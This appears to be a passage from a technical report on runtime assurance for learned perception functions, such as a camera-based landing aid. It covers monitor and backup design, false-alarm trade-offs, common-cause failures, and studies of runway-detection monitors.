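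The human benchmark is another source of doubt. Waymo's website lists the human rate of serious crashes as 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a comparison that ignored where the cars drove could be wrong by a factor of about four. The researchers adjusted for some such differences, but Waymo staff were involved in the work, and the choice of human baseline is open to dispute. Outsiders can at least check the crash counts, because Waymo bases its comparison on reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The website's benchmarks are for surface streets, so the results may not apply to motorways.

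With those reservations, this is strong evidence that the whole service injured fewer people than human drivers would have on similar roads, but weak evidence about any single learned component. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and laser sensors with maps and planning software, and the company chooses where they operate. A pedestrian detector could miss people fairly often without causing a crash if another sensor detected them or the car was moving slowly. Waymo also updated its software over the period, so different versions of the system drove the 56.7 million miles. To judge the current detector, Waymo would have to count how often it missed a person whom another sensor detected, including the times when the car stopped safely.

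## Does a separate protective layer reduce the risk?

The landing aid, like a driverless taxi with several sensors, needs something outside its network to catch errors. Its illustrative risk budget relies on a monitor to reduce dangerous guidance from 1 approach in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The case for a protective layer is that engineers can verify a simple monitor and backup much more thoroughly than a neural network. The main doubt is whether such a simple monitor can recognise the network's errors.

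### How runtime assurance works

The usual design is called runtime assurance, or the Simplex architecture. A learned function runs most of the time while a monitor checks it, and a switch selects a simpler, verified backup when the monitor finds a problem.

The standards organisation ASTM International describes this design for aircraft in its standard F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It was written mainly for drones but may also suit crewed aircraft. In the landing aid, the steps would be:

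1. An input manager checks the data that the monitor and the backup use. For example, it discards a radio position that jumps 200 metres between two readings.
2. The monitor compares the camera guidance with the radio position.
3. While the difference stays below a trigger threshold, the switch sends the camera guidance to the display.
4. Above the threshold, the switch selects the backup. Here the pilot returns to the conventional instruments and breaks off the approach if necessary.
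5. The monitor may restore the camera guidance once it is acceptable again.

The threshold that triggers the recovery lies inside a wider limit, which ASTM calls the predefined bounds. Crossing those bounds means the protection has failed. The safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the input manager, monitor, switch and backup, but the network itself can remain unassured.

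The design reduces the risk only if the monitor detects the danger in time, the backup can take over safely from the aircraft's state at that moment, and false alarms are rare enough. Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 40 metres of the correct path, and wrong guidance makes it drift sideways at 3 metres per second. The monitor takes 1 second to react, the pilot takes 3, and the aircraft needs another 4 to stop drifting. It moves 24 metres in those 8 seconds, so the monitor's alarm threshold can be no more than 16 metres from the correct path.

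Now suppose the camera and radio positions normally differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the monitor compares them once a second for 50 seconds, and the differences are independent, a threshold of 16 metres gives a false alarm on about 1 approach in 15. Raising the threshold to 20 metres reduces this to about 1 in 300, but the aircraft could then drift 44 metres. The team would need a more accurate position source or a faster response.

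ASTM requires designers to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also work out the protection's coverage, meaning the situations in which it works:

coverage = (situations where some monitor works) ∩ (situations where some backup works).

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold, and designers must ensure that the system operates only inside this coverage. This seriously restricts the landing aid. A camera aid would be most useful at a small airfield without a radio landing system, but the monitor would have nothing to compare the camera with there.

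ASTM goes further than EASA's SRM-01 and SRM-02 by presenting runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. Its standard advises designers not to use the protection to make up for a poorly designed function, but this is a recommendation ("should"), while calculating coverage is a requirement ("shall").

ASTM also expects the design to make it easier to upgrade the unassured function after approval. That would appeal to a company that retrains its network every few months. But a monitor that caught 99% of the old network's errors might catch a smaller share of the new one's, so the company would need to measure the miss rate again after each upgrade.

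### Checking inputs and checking outputs

A monitor can check whether the network is working in suitable conditions or whether its answer is right. Under EASA's proposed means of compliance SA-01-3, which covers the first check, applicants should detect inputs outside the network's ODD or outside the operating conditions of the whole system. If an input is outside only the network's ODD, other functions should help the constituent keep delivering the intended behaviour. If it is outside the whole system's conditions, the system cannot do its job, and alerts and procedures have to keep the flight safe.

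Checking distance, approach angle or time of day is fairly simple. EASA acknowledges that checking images is much harder, and suggests a detector for images that differ too much from the training data.

An output monitor compares the network's result with another sensor's reading or with what is physically possible. It can catch an error on an ordinary-looking image, which an input monitor would accept. An input monitor may react before the network makes a mistake, but it will also reject some images that the network would have handled correctly.

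SRM-02 requires protection without specifying its performance. The table shows what requirements for the landing aid might look like, with invented numbers.

| Property | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags at least 99 in 100 approaches that leave the ODD | Catches at least 99 in 100 approaches with dangerous guidance |
| Delay | Removes the guidance within 1 second of leaving the ODD | Removes the guidance within 1 second of the difference crossing the threshold |
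| False alarms | At most 1 in 200 approaches inside the ODD | At most 1 in 200 approaches with correct guidance |
| Independence | Checks flight conditions with sensors other than the network's camera | Uses a position source that needs neither the camera nor the training images |

Only the output monitor's detection rate can be used directly in the risk budget, because an input monitor could flag every approach outside the ODD and still miss all the errors the network makes inside it.

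Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200, the output monitor would raise about five false alarms in 1,000 approaches and catch about one real error. Pilots would learn that about five in six alarms are false, and might start to ignore them. The monitor would still be worthwhile if a needless go-around (a broken-off approach) is much less dangerous than wrong guidance, which seems likely in low cloud. The same may not be true of needless stops in a car that brakes hard at every alarm.

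### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

Collins Aerospace demonstrated runtime assurance on a problem set by Boeing, in which a neural network used camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives a measurable safety goal for this kind of taxiing, to keep the aircraft's true sideways distance from the centreline below 2 metres.

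Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional monitors that estimated this distance:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- The vision monitor looked for the centreline using ordinary edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, and took over if the other two were unavailable.

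The system used the estimate with the highest confidence. It then let the aircraft continue normally, slowed it or stopped it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway for every brief error.

To provoke errors, Collins trained one version of the network only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon. Collins trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

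This shows that the design can work when a network fails in an obvious way. It does not show how often the monitors would miss an error, because Cofer presents individual runs and no rates. A badly trained network may also make larger errors than a good one, and larger errors are easier to catch. Taxiing is also an easier case, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

The three monitors were also not fully independent. When a monitor calculates position by adding up velocities, a steady error of 5 centimetres per second would put the position off by 2 metres after 40 seconds. To limit this drift, the vision monitor's estimate reset the GPS position from time to time, and the inertial monitor started from the better of the other two estimates. A wrong vision estimate could therefore, in principle, spread to all three monitors.

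The vision monitor also relied on the same painted centreline as the network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists missing or obscured centreline markings among the possible causes of a taxiing aircraft going off course. Snow on the markings might cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor at the same time.

### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose that 5% of the runway network's dangerous errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1 in 100 of the others:

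0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

The pilot would then get misleading guidance on about 6 approaches in 100,000, six times the target. Even if the monitor caught all of the other 95% of errors, the rate would still be five times the target. To meet the target, the team would have to remove most of the shared causes or cut the network's error rate to about a sixth.

The best-known evidence that separately built systems share errors is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

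The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. About half of the faults they found involved more than one version. For example, several students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

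Their tables also show that a second version would have helped a great deal. An average version failed on about 700 of the million tests. Averaged over all possible pairs, both versions failed together on about 13, or roughly a fiftieth as many. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.36, so someone who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit of a second version by a factor of more than 30.

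Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. Their original conclusion did not claim that using several versions never works. They had tested one small program, mostly with inexperienced programmers.

The experiment used hand-written code, so its numbers do not carry over to neural networks, but its explanation probably does, because some inputs are hard to handle no matter who builds the system. Two networks trained on the same runway images will have the same gaps in their training, even if different teams build them. A radio receiver cannot misidentify a canal as a runway, so it is a much better basis for a monitor than a second network.

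EASA addresses the problem in another means of compliance, SA-01-9. Where the safety assessment relies on independent parts, applicants should take care that duplication brings the expected improvement, for example by checking that the parts' errors are uncorrelated. This is difficult for rare errors. If the camera and the radio source were each dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together on one approach in a million. The team could check whether smaller errors tend to coincide, but would then have to assume that large ones behave the same way.

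### Do detectors of unfamiliar images catch real errors?

Without a radio position, the monitor may have to judge the image or the network itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested such monitors on runway detection. They trained a small network to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, partly because the researchers counted a box as correct only if it closely matched the true one.

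They used three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the declared range for a landing. The second measured the brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each image, and rejected values that were rare in the training images. The third examined numbers inside the network, just before its output, and rejected patterns unlike those from correct detections.

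The table gives percentages calculated from their results. A monitor that rejected images at random would catch a share of errors equal to the share of images it rejected, so the difference between the columns shows how well each monitor recognised errors.

| Monitor | Network errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
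| Inside the network | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

The first two monitors were hardly better than random rejection. The one inside the network was about twice as good, but still missed four errors in five. With all three monitors, the network was wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% before. They also rejected 39% of the images the network got right.

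This test is harsh in some respects. The test set included images outside the declared landing range, which the position monitor correctly rejected even when the network succeeded on them. The monitors were simple ones chosen to illustrate the different types, and better ones exist. They also processed each image separately, whereas a real landing aid could use the whole sequence.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the test images with effects such as fog, blur and noise. With a medium change in brightness, the monitor for unfamiliar images caught 99% of the errors, but only by rejecting 98% of the images. That may be acceptable if such images are rare. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the same monitor caught only 16% of those errors.

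Heavy noise was the clearest example of a shared cause of failure. It raised the network's error rate to 82%, and the monitor inside the network caught only 6% of the errors. The noise disturbed both the network's answers and the signals this monitor relied on. Dario and colleagues conclude that a monitor tied to the network is more sensitive to whatever disturbs the network, and they recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first.

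Their review of earlier research explains why unfamiliarity is a rough guide to error. A network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on one that closely resembles its training data. A monitor can therefore be excellent at recognising unfamiliar images but poor at preventing accidents. To support a claim about risk, a team has to measure how well the monitor detects the network's actual errors.

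*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) pursues this more direct aim by training a second network to recognise failures from the first network's activity at several layers. The training starts with ordinary mistakes, then adds rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally images deliberately altered to cause errors. The second network has 1.3 million parameters, about 5% as many as the image-recognition network it monitors.

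That is small for a neural network, but far too large for a person to review number by number. A learned monitor therefore raises the original assurance problem again. ASTM's design would require engineers to show that the monitor is trustworthy and to determine in advance where it works. Nobody has a reliable way to determine where a detector that learned from images will work.

Dario and colleagues consider the false alarm rate of current monitors too high for safety-critical systems. A simple image monitor should probably receive little credit in the landing aid's risk budget, though it is still useful for recording unusual images for engineers to study later. The requirement to catch 99 of every 100 errors looks realistic only with a separate source of position data.

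### The pilot as backup

ASTM allows a person to serve as the backup, but it also gives an example in which an automatic system backs up a person. Some US Air Force F-16s have a system that detects an imminent collision with the ground. An autopilot then takes over, steers the aircraft away and returns control to the pilot. ASTM treats the pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

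An off switch helps against errors that the pilot can see and that last for some time. Reporting such an error also protects later flights if the manufacturer acts on the report.

The switch helps little if the pilot notices the wrong guidance too late. Suppose the aircraft flies down a 3-degree path at 60 metres per second, and the cloud ends 30 metres above the ground. The pilot first sees the runway about 9 seconds before touchdown. If the pilot then takes 6 seconds to realise that the guidance was wrong, the aircraft is only about 11 metres above the ground. Turning off the display then removes the wrong guidance but does not correct the aircraft's path.

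An automatic monitor can help by diagnosing the problem for the pilot, who then only has to fly a practised go-around. This protects much better than an off switch alone, provided the alarm comes early and pilots still trust it.

At Level 2, where the system acts under human oversight, EASA requires that the user be able to intervene in every decision. Its ethics objective ET-02 also rules out systems that risk creating overreliance, which it defines as reliance that leaves the user unable to oversee the system. By that definition, even a well-trained pilot is overreliant on the landing aid when flying in cloud with no other source of position. A second instrument would address this better than more training.

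### Functions without a simple backup

The design works only if staying safe is easier than doing the job. For example, a taxiing aircraft can stop, and one on approach can usually climb away if it has enough height and fuel and a way to navigate. For a later project on avoiding other aircraft, Collins planned a conventional avoidance function alongside the learned one.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For many tasks that involve interpreting images, they seem unable to. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. If a conventional program could recognise pedestrians reliably enough to check the network, the manufacturer would have little reason to use the network.

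A backup can also create danger, for example by braking hard when another car is close behind. Slowing down gently is safer, but only if the monitor detects early enough that the network may be wrong.

The hardest cases are those in which the system must act immediately. Suppose a drone loses its engine over a town and uses a neural network to choose a landing site from camera images. It cannot hover or make a second attempt. A monitor might correctly detect that the scene is unfamiliar, but without another way to find an empty site, the system has no safe option to switch to. Engineers could give the drone a simple backup by restricting it to routes with preselected landing sites. On any other route, the safety of the landing would depend on the network's error rate.
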